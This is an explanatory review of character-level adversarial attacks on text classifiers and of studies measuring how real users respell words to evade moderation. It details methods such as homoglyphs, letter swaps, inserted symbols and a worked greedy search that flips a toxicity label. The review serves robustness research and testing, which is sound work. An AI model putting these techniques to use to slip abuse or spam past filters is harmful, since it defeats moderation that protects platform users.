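# How closely character-level text attacks match the spelling changes real people make

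## Why spelling changes fool classifiers, and what "realistic" can mean

A text classifier is a program that labels writing, for example as "spam" or "legitimate", or as "toxic" or "harmless". Websites run classifiers over comments, reviews and chat because there is too much text for human moderators to check. A character-level attack adds, drops, swaps or replaces characters in some words so that the classifier gets the label wrong but people can still read the text. Since the late 2010s, researchers have written many programs to make these changes automatically. People online were respelling words long before that, and their respellings often look different from the ones the programs produce. Anyone testing how well a classifier will work in practice has to decide which kind of respelling to use.

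### From letters to tokens

Before most current classifiers can process a sentence such as "That was a stupid idea", a tokeniser splits it into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. Each token has a number in the tokeniser's fixed vocabulary, and for each number the model holds a vector (a list of values) that training adjusts. "Stupid" is common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies. If it appears mostly in insults in the training comments, its vector comes to push the label towards "toxic".

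If a 1 replaces the i in "stupid", the vocabulary has no entry for the result, "stup1d", so the tokeniser splits it into pieces, perhaps "stup", "1" and "d" (the exact split varies between tokenisers). These pieces aren't particularly associated with insults, so the classifier receives three weakly informative numbers instead of one strongly informative one. A person still reads the word as a slightly odd "stupid". Sperduti and Moreo (2025) recount in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that psychologists have long known that people cope well even with words whose inner letters are out of order.

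Very small spelling changes can move token boundaries. In *LiteToken* (2026), the correctly spelled "assembly" is a single token, but a third "s" splits it into two, one of them the rare fragment "sembly". *TokSuite* (2025) reports that in Turkish, one wrong consonant in a suffix can rearrange the token boundaries of the whole word. Even correctly spelled variants of a word cause some of this trouble. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe (2026) counts 22 distinct tokens among the variants of one word, and a model has to learn that they are all related. Ordinary text contains plenty of examples of standard variants, but it may contain hardly any of "stup1d".

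It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the cutting itself. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that language models generally did better on inputs in which no natural word broke into pieces, but that is a correlation, and inputs with rare words may be harder for other reasons. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) suggests the effect of cutting alone may be small. It tested a mid-sized language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on correctly spelled Chinese text cut up character by character, and the model's score on an exam benchmark fell only from 77.8 to 74.2. So a capable model can tolerate strange cuts when the characters are right, but a respelling changes the characters too.

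*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest evidence that the form of the input causes these errors. The researchers attacked two widely used models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training each to detect abusive comments. One of the attacks, VIPER, only adds accents to letters. It flipped RoBERTa's label on 99 to 100 per cent of the texts the model had labelled correctly, but only 1 to 13 per cent for BERT, which strips accents before it tokenises. Adding an accent-stripping step before RoBERTa reduced its figure to between 5 and 17 per cent. Capital letters work in a similar way. The BERT version they used ignored case, so "democRATs" and "democrats" were the same input to BERT but different words to RoBERTa.

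### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a changed spelling of a word that should leave its meaning intact, whether or not it fools a model. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a database of such spellings, likewise includes *x′* in the set of altered versions of a text *x* even if a classifier *f* doesn't change its answer.

An adversarial example, by contrast, is defined relative to a particular model. If *f* gives *x* its correct label *y*, then a perturbed text *x′* is an adversarial example for *f* when *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. Changing "Democrats" to "DemocRATs" can be part of an adversarial example for RoBERTa, but that change alone cannot fool a BERT that ignores case, because the model receives the same input either way.

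Other papers define the term more narrowly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, requires that the perturbation fool the model and also obey linguistic constraints, such as preserving the meaning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), adopts a definition that requires an attacker to have designed the input to cause a mistake. Under that definition, an accidental typo that gets an insult past a filter does not count.

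Perturbations also differ in origin. Rule-made perturbations come from operations that researchers designed, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, while human-written ones come from text that people wrote. Sperduti and Moreo call the two "synthetic" and "natural", and warn that the boundary is not sharp because a person could plausibly type anything a program generates. "Demorcats", for example, might come from either. The labels refer to where someone got a string, which often can't be determined from the string alone.

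### Who alters text, and why

Some people respell words to get past a filter. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million messages from a gaming platform popular with children, then followed 94 users whose messages the platform had already filtered. Across 12,612 messages, those users tried digits and symbols in place of letters, alternative spellings, code words, and messages split over several lines. But people who evade filters aren't always hostile. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists respellings such as "droogs" for "drugs" among the ways users avoid moderation.

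People also respell words for reasons that have little to do with filters. They stretch a word for emphasis, as in "diiirty". *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) describes how writing letters as digits began partly as a way to avoid keyword searches and also became a group style, for instance among young players of computer games. Many other odd spellings are typing errors.

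Mocking respellings are harder to fit under the definition of a perturbation. "DemocRATs" still refers to the Democrats, but it carries an insult that "democrats" does not. *CRYPTEXT* searched Twitter for posts from November 2021 and found that 67 per cent of those containing "democrats" were negative in tone. Adding the respelled forms to the query raised the share to 87 per cent. For "vaccine", it rose from 46 to 61 per cent. A classifier that rates "democRATs" as more hostile than "democrats" may be right, in which case a tester who counts the changed answer as an error has mislabelled the example.

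People can make the same spelling change for different reasons. *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* (2022) notes that people may use digits and lookalike characters in Thai posts for style or to get around a forum's list of banned words. A collection of human-written perturbations therefore mixes changes made for different reasons. Le and colleagues overstate when they describe the contents of *CRYPTEXT* as attacks by humans, because by their own account "democRATs" is spelled that way for emphasis.

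### Four meanings of "realistic"

Papers that call a test realistic can mean at least four different things, and a perturbation that is realistic in one sense may not be in another.

The weakest claim is that a spelling is attested, meaning that someone has used it in a corpus of human writing. *Perturbations in the Wild*, by Le and colleagues, applied a stricter test for one of its counts, requiring at least 50 different Reddit commenters to have used the spelling. The second sense is natural frequency, meaning that spellings appear about as often as they do in human writing, which attestation does not guarantee. The *CRYPTEXT* tool replaces a set share of the words in a text, say 25 or 50 per cent, with spellings from its database, all of which people have written. But the tester chooses the share, and the method as described picks both the words and their replacements at random, so "the"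 is as likely to be changed as "dirty", and common spellings are no more likely to be used than rare ones.

A test that did reproduce natural frequencies would contain a lot of unaltered text and a lot of ordinary slips, such as "That was a stupid idae." This error is natural, but it wouldn't help anyone evade a filter, because the insulting word, "stupid", is intact.

In the third sense, a text is realistic if readers take it for human writing. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, show a film review in which a program had changed "graced" to "gaced". They suggest that a reader might well take this for a typing error, which would make it realistic in this sense even if no corpus contained "gaced". On average, though, texts from that program did look somewhat more suspicious than unaltered ones, at 2.55 against 2.05 on a five-point scale.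 Spellings that people do use can also fail to look human. One spelling of the Spanish *vacuna* ("vaccine") in the 2022 study of camouflaged words is mostly punctuation, and a reader could easily take it for a corrupted file.

The fourth sense of "realistic" concerns what the attacker knows and is willing to do. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that someone trying to post an offensive message learns only whether it passed, knows nothing about language technology, and will not try hundreds of versions. Many published attacks don't fit that description. In their comparison, one word-replacing attack queried the classifier nearly 4,000 times per article on average on one set of news articles. By this standard, the attack in *Perturbations in the Wild* is only partly realistic. It uses spellings found in real text, but it chooses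 among them by measuring how far each one lowers the model's probability for the correct label, which someone posting a comment can't see. By contrast, putting a stray symbol in the middle of "foolish" suits this attacker well because it takes no skill, however odd the result looks.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters if altered text looks odd. Chen and colleagues hold that an insult only needs to get past the classifier and be understood. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* and concluded that existing attacks are impractical wherever humans check the text, though they studied replaced words, not changed spellings. Much of the disagreement comes from having different readers in mind. Gilmer and colleagues describe viewers of a pirated boxing match who tolerate a badly cropped picture because they want to see the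 fight. The target of an insult will also understand "stup1d", even if they don't want to. But a fake product review fails if shoppers think a machine has tampered with it.

### Worst-case and average-case tests

Suppose a tester has settled on *P*(*x*), the set of altered versions of a text *x* that the test allows. There are two quite different ways to use it. An average-case test draws versions at random from a stated distribution *Q* over that set and records how often the classifier errs:

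$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q(x)}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x') \neq y)\big]$$

A worst-case test searches the set for the version that hurts the model most, and counts the text as lost if any version succeeds:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x' \in P(x)} \mathbf{1}(f(x') \neq y)$$

Here **1** equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is an average, in the first place over texts. The average-case figure is the error rate to expect if people write in the way *Q* describes. The worst-case figure is the share of texts that have at least one permitted respelling that fools the classifier. If a comment has 50 permitted respellings, all equally likely, and one of them fools the classifier, that comment counts as 2 per cent error in the average case and 100 per cent in the worst case. In practice nobody can try every version of a long text,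 so a search that finds no such respelling is only weak evidence that none exists. Gilmer and colleagues, writing mostly about images, count 18 proposed defences that better searches later showed to be weaker than first reported.

The same system can do much worse against replacements chosen by a search than against random ones. Le and colleagues ran 200 toxic comments through Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service that news sites and forums use. They report its precision, which here seems to mean the share of comments it still flagged, since all of them were toxic. Precision was 0.95 on clean text, 0.90 with a quarter of each text replaced at random by human-written perturbations, and 0.82 with half replaced. It was 0.12 when a search looked for the most damaging replacements. The search could also use rule-made candidates, so the comparison is not exact, but a good deal of such a large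 drop is due to the search.

Average-case tests remain common. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which presents a detector of harmful chat, reports that replacing half of the content words in Chinese messages with their romanised spelling lowered the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) by only 0.0014. This is reassuring about romanised spelling at that rate, but it doesn't show how the detector would fare against a sender who keeps trying. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 standard text alterations, is largely meant to let different studies run the same test. It cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who found accuracy losses of up to 12 per cent and a reversed ranking between two models in 63 per cent of cases under a single alteration. Even an average-case test can therefore change which model a buyer should choose.

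The argument for considering the worst case is that attackers respond to the defence. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who settle on a method without regard to the classifier from those who adjust to whatever it lets through. The first group's output has a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. When attackers adjust, no fixed distribution exists, and last year's frequencies describe what people wrote to get past last year's filter. The Roblox study directly supports this, because users whose messages the platform had blocked changed their wording and refined what worked. Kaushik and Hasan chose those users because they had been filtered before, so the study does not show how common such persistence is.

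But some researchers complain that defenders can put a great deal of effort into stopping alterations nobody uses. Gilmer and colleagues themselves make this complaint about research that protects road-sign recognition against subtle changes to a stop sign, when a vandal could just knock the sign over. They add that a model that resists such changes but does worse on ordinary signs would be a poor trade-off. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that for many attacks demonstrated by academics, it is unclear who would want to carry them out in real life. The Roblox users' methods also support the complaint, since they were simple and required no knowledge of the model.

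Both arguments seem right, and they conflict less than they appear to, because a worst case depends on which attacks are allowed. A tester can search hard while limiting the search to spellings people have used, a handful of attempts per message, and the pass-or-fail answer a real sender would get. Such a test allows for adaptation without assuming an attacker unlike any seen in practice. It will miss spellings invented later, so testers need to revise the limits as new spellings appear.

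## The rules researchers designed

A tester who generates rule-made perturbations with a published program also adopts its designers' assumptions about which words people alter and how often they use each spelling. The original papers list their operations clearly but cover these assumptions much less fully, so readers have to infer some of them from the algorithms.

### Choosing the word to misspell

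In early 2017 a new demonstration page for Perspective let anyone type a comment and see its toxicity score. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine of the page's sample comments and respelled the insulting words by putting a dot between two letters, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or putting spaces between all the letters. The score for "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89 per cent to 17 per cent when "stupid" was changed to "stuipd". All nine comments scored 79 per cent or above before the changes and 20 per cent or below after them.

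The researchers picked the words and changes by hand, varying the type of error to show a range rather than looking for the most damaging one. They only wanted to know whether the service would miss an insult that a reader could still see, so they gave no evidence that people write "st.upid". They noticed that a respelling that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such respellings.

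Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated the procedure in a program called DeepWordBug. "Black-box" means that the program has access only to the classifier's output. It first scores each word by how much the word affects that output, using one of four methods. One method replaces the word with a marker for "unknown word" and measures how much the classifier's score changes. Another takes the text up to and including the word and compares the classifier's output with and without the word. A third does the same with the text from the word onwards, and the fourth combines the second and third.

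DeepWordBug then misspells the top-scoring words. It can swap two adjacent letters, replace a letter with a random one, delete a random letter or insert one, so "Computer" might become "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". It works down the ranking until it reaches a limit on edits, which was 30 in the main experiments. The program makes only one change per word, and the news items in one of the test sets average about 41 words, so 30 replaced letters are enough to misspell nearly three-quarters of an average item. In one of the paper's examples, a business email about a gas system, the program altered 14 of 23 words, including "subject", "would", "you" and "have".

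The choice of word mattered much more than the choice of misspelling. Against a model that read whole words, altering the words picked by the best scoring method cut accuracy by an average of 68 per cent of its original value, while altering random words cut it by 7 per cent. The four operations differed little, except that a swap counts as two edits and so uses up the edit allowance faster. The model had a fixed dictionary and treated every string outside it as the same "unknown" token, so "stuipd" and "stupxd" were identical inputs. Gao and colleagues therefore had no practical reason to find out which misspellings people make. The choice of misspelling matters more for current classifiers, because their tokenisers split different misspellings into different fragments.

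The human evidence in the paper comes from a psychological study of reading, in which swapped letters slowed readers by about 11 per cent. This supports the claim that people will understand "stuipd", but does not show how often anyone writes it.

### The greedy search

In 2018 Li, Ji and colleagues, in *TextBugger*, added a step in which the program tries several misspellings of the same word on the classifier and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. If the label has not changed, the program moves on to the next word. Programmers call this a greedy search because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. Le and colleagues describe the same loop as common among black-box attacks and use it in their own.

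TextBugger measures the importance of a word by deleting it. For the word *w*ᵢ in a text of *n* words, the importance is

$$C_i = F_y(w_1,\dots,w_n) - F_y(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},w_{i+1},\dots,w_n)$$

where *F*ᵧ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y*. In longer texts the program ranks the sentences first, then the words within them.

Suppose a classifier gives the comment "That was a stupid and dirty trick" a 0.92 probability of being toxic, and that the label flips below 0.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Deleting "stupid" lowers the probability to 0.55, so its importance is 0.37. "Dirty" has an importance of 0.18 and "trick" 0.05, and the other four words hardly matter. The search starts with "stupid", keeps the best replacement, and then tries "dirty":

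| Word | Spelling tried | Probability of "toxic" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | stupd | 0.71 | rejected |
| stupid | stuipd | 0.66 | rejected |
| stupid | stup1d | 0.58 | kept; label still "toxic" |
| dirty | diry | 0.55 | rejected |
| dirty | di rty | 0.52 | rejected |
| dirty | d1rty | 0.51 | rejected |
| dirty | drity | 0.44 | kept; label flips |

The search stops at "That was a stup1d and drity trick". It has queried the classifier 15 times: once for the original comment, seven times to delete each word in turn, and seven times to try the spellings. The result combines a digit with what looks like a typo. Someone who writes "stup1d" on purpose would be more likely to write "d1rty" as well, but that version's score stayed just above the threshold, and the search doesn't check whether a combination looks human. The search can also miss a successful combination because it never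 returns to "stupid" after moving on to the next word.

TextBugger has four character operations, which insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a character with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour. (A fifth operation replaces the whole word with a similar one.) Deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters alone. The paper allows inserted spaces only in words shorter than six characters, to avoid splitting a long word into two real ones, though its own examples include "f oolish", which has seven letters.

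To preserve the meaning, the program also gives up if a separate language model's similarity score for the old and new texts falls to 0.8 or below. Le and colleagues object that such scores don't suit character-level attacks, because the models that produce them learned mostly from correctly spelled text.

Li and colleagues write that people commonly swap letters when they type quickly, but they give no data. Even if all four operations were common in human writing, TextBugger's search would distort their proportions. When the researchers attacked commercial services that rate film reviews as positive or negative, TextBugger inserted spaces most often against Microsoft and Amazon, and replaced characters most often against IBM. On toxic comments, it replaced characters most often against every system they tested. The mix of misspellings in its outputs therefore depends heavily on the classifier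 under attack, which makes those outputs a poor guide to what people write.

### Altering letters at random

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) introduced VIPER, short for "visual perturber", in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. It goes through a text character by character, without any search, and each character has the same fixed probability *p* of being replaced, whatever word it is in. The substitute comes from a list of up to 20 characters that resemble the original. The researchers considered targeting important words but decided against it, partly because those words differ from one task to another.

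They attacked classifiers with two sets of substitutes. The simpler set contains one accented version of each letter. The larger set uses the official character descriptions in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. It includes any character whose description names the same letter in the same case, so "a" can become "à" or a Cyrillic letter. Some of these substitutes don't look much like the original letter. For "i", the set includes the Cyrillic "и", which looks more like a backwards "n". Le and colleagues describe VIPER as adding accents, which fits the simpler set but only part of the larger one.

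As evidence that people write this way, the paper gives a few examples, including the gamers' spellings "n00b" and "1337". But the set based on Unicode descriptions could not have produced "1337", because Unicode describes "1" as a digit, not as a version of "i" or "l". The simpler set could not have produced it either, because it has only accented letters. A third set, built by comparing pictures of characters, includes "1" as a substitute for "i", but the researchers used it only for their defences. The paper has better evidence that people can read altered text, since six people restored altered sentences to standard spelling with few mistakes.

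A year later Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, published a catalogue of ten operations (nine, according to the abstract). Their program, Zéroe, also picks words at random, and aims to alter 20, 50 or 80 per cent of them. The evidence behind the operations varies a good deal:

| Operation | "Stupid" might become | Support offered in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the inner letters | sutipd | A study of reading |
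| Shuffle all the letters | dpusti | None; included for completeness |
| Insert symbols | st:up:id | Said to be typical of social media |
| Remove the vowels | stpd | Habits in text messages and on social media |
| Cut the last letter | stupi | Research on how people predict word endings |
| Join neighbouring words | stupididea | Research on how infants separate words |
| Hit a neighbouring key | stupod | Meant to imitate typing errors |
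| Use a recorded typing error | (depends on the list) | Errors from Wikipedia's edit history |
| Respell by sound | stoopid | A study of creative spelling in text messages |
| Use look-alike characters | stüpìd | Earlier work on VIPER |

Only the recorded typing errors are human-written perturbations. The support for removing vowels and respelling by sound comes from work on writing, but several other operations rest on research into how people read or hear words. For inserted symbols, Eger and Benz cite Hosseini and colleagues, who made up dotted words to test Perspective. Hosseini and colleagues showed that inserted dots can fool a classifier, but not that they are common on social media. Eger and Benz acknowledge in their introduction that their alterations are "not always natural", meaning that many may be rare in large collections of text.

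### The frequencies hidden in a rule

A program that alters text at random gives every possible spelling some probability, even if its authors never write it down. These probabilities form the distribution *Q* of an average-case test.

DeepWordBug's replacement rule changes one letter of a word to a random other letter. "Stupid" has six letters, and each can become any of 25 others, which makes 150 possible misspellings. If "random" means equally likely, as it usually does, each has a probability of 1 in 150. "Stupod", a slip to the next key, is then no more likely than "stupxd". One misspelling in six changes the first letter. The rule can't produce "stup1d", because it uses only letters. The program can't produce "diiirty" either, because that needs two extra letters and the program allows only one change per word.

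VIPER is more likely to alter longer words. If it changes each letter with probability *p*, the chance that it changes at least one letter in a word of *n* letters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1, that is 47 per cent for "stupid" and 52 per cent for "because", so the harmless word is slightly more likely to change than the insult. With *p* at 0.4, the chance for "stupid" rises to 95 per cent. The tester chooses *p*. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) used both values, 0.1 to keep the text readable and 0.4 to give the attack a better chance of working. Neither value came from measuring how much people alter their spelling.

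In Zéroe's look-alike character attack, the same setting determines both the share of words altered and the share of letters replaced within each of them. The attack therefore replaces about 4 per cent of all letters at the 20 per cent setting (0.2 × 0.2) and about 64 per cent at the 80 per cent setting. The operation that cuts a word's last letter never removes more than one letter per word. Eger and Benz warn that their operations are not directly comparable for this reason, and a chart that ranks them by damage at the same setting partly reflects how much text each one changes. The insertion rule is also as likely to add a curly bracket as a full stop, though the full stop is much easier to reach on most keyboards.

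People also tend to repeat one substitution throughout a text, which independent random draws don't reproduce. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* presents a simulator that replaces letters with digits and symbols, inserts punctuation, or reverses the order of syllables. The researchers observe this tendency to repeat in users, but when a letter has several possible substitutes, their simulator gives each the same chance. If it replaced both "a"s in "vaccination" and chose independently between "@" and "4" each time, half the results would be mixtures such as "v@ccin4tion". With ten possible substitutes, nine in ten would be mixed.

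The simulator has an option that forces it to repeat a substitution, and the researchers switched this option on with a probability of 0.6 when they generated their dataset. They do not say how consistent real users are, so 0.6 appears to be a guess too. They are open about guessing the mix of techniques, which they say they believe best reflects reality. Ten per cent of the alterations reverse syllables. Of the rest, 45 per cent replace letters, 25 per cent insert punctuation and 30 per cent do both.

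The simulator's rule for choosing which words to alter is easier to defend. It picks up to five words that best represent the meaning of the text, on the grounds that people who hide something from a filter usually alter the key words. This is closer to deliberate evasion than VIPER's method, which ignores meaning, but it would not suit a test of ordinary typing errors.

Researchers still set alteration rates by hand. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tests a detector of machine-written text by replacing between 5 and 30 per cent of the characters with homoglyphs. Even the lowest rate changes about 14 characters per text. Testing at a series of rates shows how quickly a detector fails as the alterations increase, but not how often it will fail in use.

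### When the same name means different attacks

Le and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as an attack that replaces characters with homoglyphs, but none of the four operations in the original paper does that. Their results suggest that they did test a different version. They counted all the forms that each attack could make from five offensive words, and the total for DeepWordBug was only 31, whereas replacing one letter at random would produce 100 forms of a single four-letter word. They also tried a normaliser that turns homoglyphs back into ordinary letters. It could not have repaired swapped letters, as in "stuipd", but it cut DeepWordBug's success rate against BERT from 50–68 per cent to 1–6 per cent.

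The homoglyphs probably came from OpenAttack, the toolkit of ready-made attacks that Le and colleagues used for all their tests. A rival toolkit, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), stays closer to the original DeepWordBug. It builds every attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming words, and a search method. *ProTransformer* (2024), which uses TextAttack's default settings, lists DeepWordBug's four original operations and the same limit of 30 edits, with a greedy search through the words in order of importance.

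The original paper also uses more than one version of DeepWordBug. Against a second model, which read text character by character, Gao and colleagues replaced letters with spaces. When they tested a spelling corrector, they also tried changing two letters per word. Two papers that both report results for "DeepWordBug" may therefore have tested different spellings. Le and colleagues compare DeepWordBug's output with real comments, but their figures almost certainly describe homoglyphs, so a tester can't use them to estimate how often people make the random misspellings that Gao and colleagues designed.

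## Sampling and labelling real messages

Testers can measure how often people alter words, and which alterations they prefer, by sampling real messages and counting. Different samples answer different questions. A random sample of a platform's messages shows how common altered words are there. A sample of only toxic messages yields more altered words for the same reading time, but it doesn't show how often people respell words in harmless messages. Tracking users after a filter blocks their messages shows how they respond, but not how many other people do the same. Researchers can also survey people to ask why they respelled a word, which a reader can only guess from the message.

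The result also depends on what the researchers divide by. Suppose 990 toxic comments contain "stupid" and another ten each contain a different respelling of it. Then 1 per cent of the comments contain an altered word, but ten of the 11 distinct spellings, or 91 per cent, are altered. Published figures use both denominators, so they can differ widely even if people behave the same way.

### How common altered words are

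Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, wanted to test moderation software with changes that users actually make, so they first read 2,000 real messages to identify those changes. They drew the messages at random from four public collections. The two English collections contain 5,574 text messages from a British forum where people reported spam, and 24,802 tweets. The two Chinese collections contain about 10,000 comments from the shopping site Taobao and 2,500 abusive or sexual sentences from Chinese websites.

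Three trained annotators who knew both languages independently read every message and judged whether it was toxic (abuse, spam or pornography) and whether someone had intentionally altered it to get past moderation software. The majority answer counted. The annotators judged 1,476 messages toxic and 121 of those (8.2 per cent) intentionally altered. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for these collections is probably between 7 and 10 per cent.

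A bigger problem is that the collections may not represent ordinary messages well. Nearly three-quarters of the sample was toxic, presumably because most of the collections were compiled to study toxic text. A collection built by searching for listed offensive words will also contain few respelled ones, because the search won't match them. The tweets come from a collection published in 2017, so they can't reflect anything users have learned about filters since then.

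Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, used newer and far more plentiful data. They collected 620,045 posts written between January 2024 and May 2025 on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and Reddit, a mostly English discussion site. The posts came from communities devoted to otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women) and, for comparison, to games in general. The researchers labelled 4,308 posts by hand and used language models to label the full set. They then extracted the distinct words that made posts toxic, which they call unique toxic spans, and sorted the disguised or coded ones into four kinds:

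| Kind | Share of 4,013 spans on Weibo | Share of 606 spans on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Substituted characters or symbols | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji in place of words | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

The totals in the last row are mostly normally spelled slang, such as "salty" for "upset". Only the substitutions, and arguably the abbreviations, are perturbations. Some substitutions replace a word with one that sounds similar. For example, people write a Chinese word for "rubbish" with the characters for "spicy chicken". The percentages correspond to about 202 substituted spellings on Weibo and two on Reddit.

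These are shares of distinct words, so they don't show how many posts contain an altered word. For Weibo, Zhang and colleagues found that 16,700 of 24,311 toxic posts (69 per cent) used at least one of these strategies. That is much higher than the 40 per cent share of distinct words, perhaps because a few slang terms recur in many posts, but they don't break the posts down by kind of strategy. The total of 24,311 is also puzzling, because at the toxicity rate they report, the general otome community on Weibo alone should contain about 27,000 toxic posts.

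A tester can combine the two studies to estimate roughly how often deliberately altered toxic posts appear in ordinary traffic. In the general otome community on Reddit, 3.71 per cent of posts were toxic. If 8.2 per cent of those contained a deliberate alteration, as in the 2023 pilot, about one post in 330 would be both toxic and altered. In the equivalent Weibo community, where 22.2 per cent of posts were toxic, the figure would be one in 55. Both estimates assume that the 8.2 per cent rate holds on other platforms and in other years, which nobody has checked.

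### Which alterations people choose

Wang and colleagues sorted the alterations in their 121 messages into eleven methods. The counts below follow from their percentages, and the last column is a 95 per cent interval for each share:

| Method | English example | Messages | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with one that sounds like it | nite | 44 | 36.4% | 28–45% |
| Abbreviate | ASAP | 19 | 15.7% | 10–23% |
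| Switch language or script | hola | 18 | 14.9% | 10–22% |
| Insert extra characters | st\*up\*id | 16 | 13.2% | 8–20% |
| Use look-alike characters | stup1d | 15 | 12.3% | 8–19% |
| Mask a character | st\*pid | 9 | 7.4% | 4–14% |
| Split a word with a space | stu pid | 8 | 6.6% | 3–13% |
| Split a character into parts | VV for W | 6 | 5.0% | 2–10% |
| Swap characters | stuipd | 5 | 4.1% | 2–9% |
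| Surround the message with harmless text | (whole sentences) | 3 | 2.5% | 1–7% |
| Merge characters | Eam for Earn | 1 | 0.8% | 0–5% |

The shares add up to 118.9 per cent, but they should total 100, because the researchers say they assigned any example that fitted several methods to one of them at random. Most likely, some messages contained more than one alteration and the researchers counted each one separately.

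Most of the counts are too small to rank the methods with any confidence. For a method found in *k* of *n* messages, with *p* = *k*/*n*, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true shares that fit the data reasonably well:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Splitting a word with a space occurred in 8 of 121 messages, so *p* is 0.066 and the interval runs from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent. The true share could be about half the reported one or nearly double it. Swapping characters, at 4.1 per cent, might be more common than splitting words. Substitution by sound is the only method whose share clearly differs from the others.

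Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the messages are independent. Spammers reuse their wording, so several of the 121 messages may come from one sender and share that sender's spelling habits.

A larger sample would help, and it is easy to work out how large. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of their hand-labelled samples with the usual formula for estimating a share to within a margin *E*:

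$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

With *p* at 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, and *E* at 0.05, this gives 384. Wang and colleagues would have needed 384 altered messages, instead of 121, to estimate each method's share to within five percentage points. At the rate they found altered messages, they would have had to read about 6,300 messages, roughly three times as many as they did.

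### Chinese and English practice

The 36.4 per cent figure for substitution by sound combines Chinese and English, although this kind of substitution is easier in Chinese. Many Chinese characters share a sound, and people often type by entering the sound in Latin letters and picking a character from a list, so choosing the wrong one on purpose takes almost no effort. English writers have fewer ready-made options, and many of these, such as "nite", are familiar informal spellings.

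Wang and colleagues don't give separate shares for the two languages, and the mix of languages in their sample is hard to reconstruct. They put the Taobao collection at about 10,000 comments, but a table in Wang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which includes the same pilot study, lists 60,000. If the researchers pooled the four collections before sampling, English messages would make up 71 per cent of the sample with the smaller Taobao figure and 33 per cent with the larger. They may instead have drawn equal numbers from each collection. The table's figure of 36 per cent for sound-based respellings is therefore not a reliable rate to use when testing an English classifier.

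Some of the other methods also work differently in the two scripts. A Chinese writer can split the character for "good" into its two halves, which are the characters for "woman" and "child", or merge the two characters for "no need" into one. The nearest English equivalents, such as "VV" for "W", work only for the few letters that happen to look like combinations of others. Chinese writers can also switch between traditional and simplified characters, which a Chinese reader will often barely notice, or shorten a phrase to the first letter of each romanized syllable, as in "yyds" for a phrase meaning "eternal god".

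The otome study separates the languages, and substitution was about 15 times as common among toxic words on Weibo as on Reddit. But the platforms differ in more than language. In a sample of toxic posts that the researchers read closely, 55.4 per cent of those on Weibo involved attacks between factions or words that mark someone as belonging to one, against 9.8 per cent on Reddit. The Reddit posts were more often complaints about characters or game companies. The platforms also moderate posts differently, and Zhang and colleagues used a different language model to find the toxic posts on each. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and the way the researchers extracted English words may have widened it.

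### Whether the writer meant it

The annotators in the 2023 pilot had to judge from the message alone whether each writer meant to evade moderation, so they would probably have passed over changes that look like accidents. "Stuipd" looks the same whether a spammer typed it deliberately or someone typed too fast. The low count for swapped characters may therefore partly reflect which changes annotators were willing to call intentional. Plain deletion, as in "stupd", isn't among the eleven methods, possibly for the same reason.

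Other methods may be in the table even though the people using them weren't trying to evade a filter. Wang and colleagues say that people use first letters "for convenience", which doesn't fit a category of intentional evasion very well. Senders also had a reason to write "nite" to save space, since standard text messages hold 160 characters. People also put an asterisk in a swear word out of politeness.

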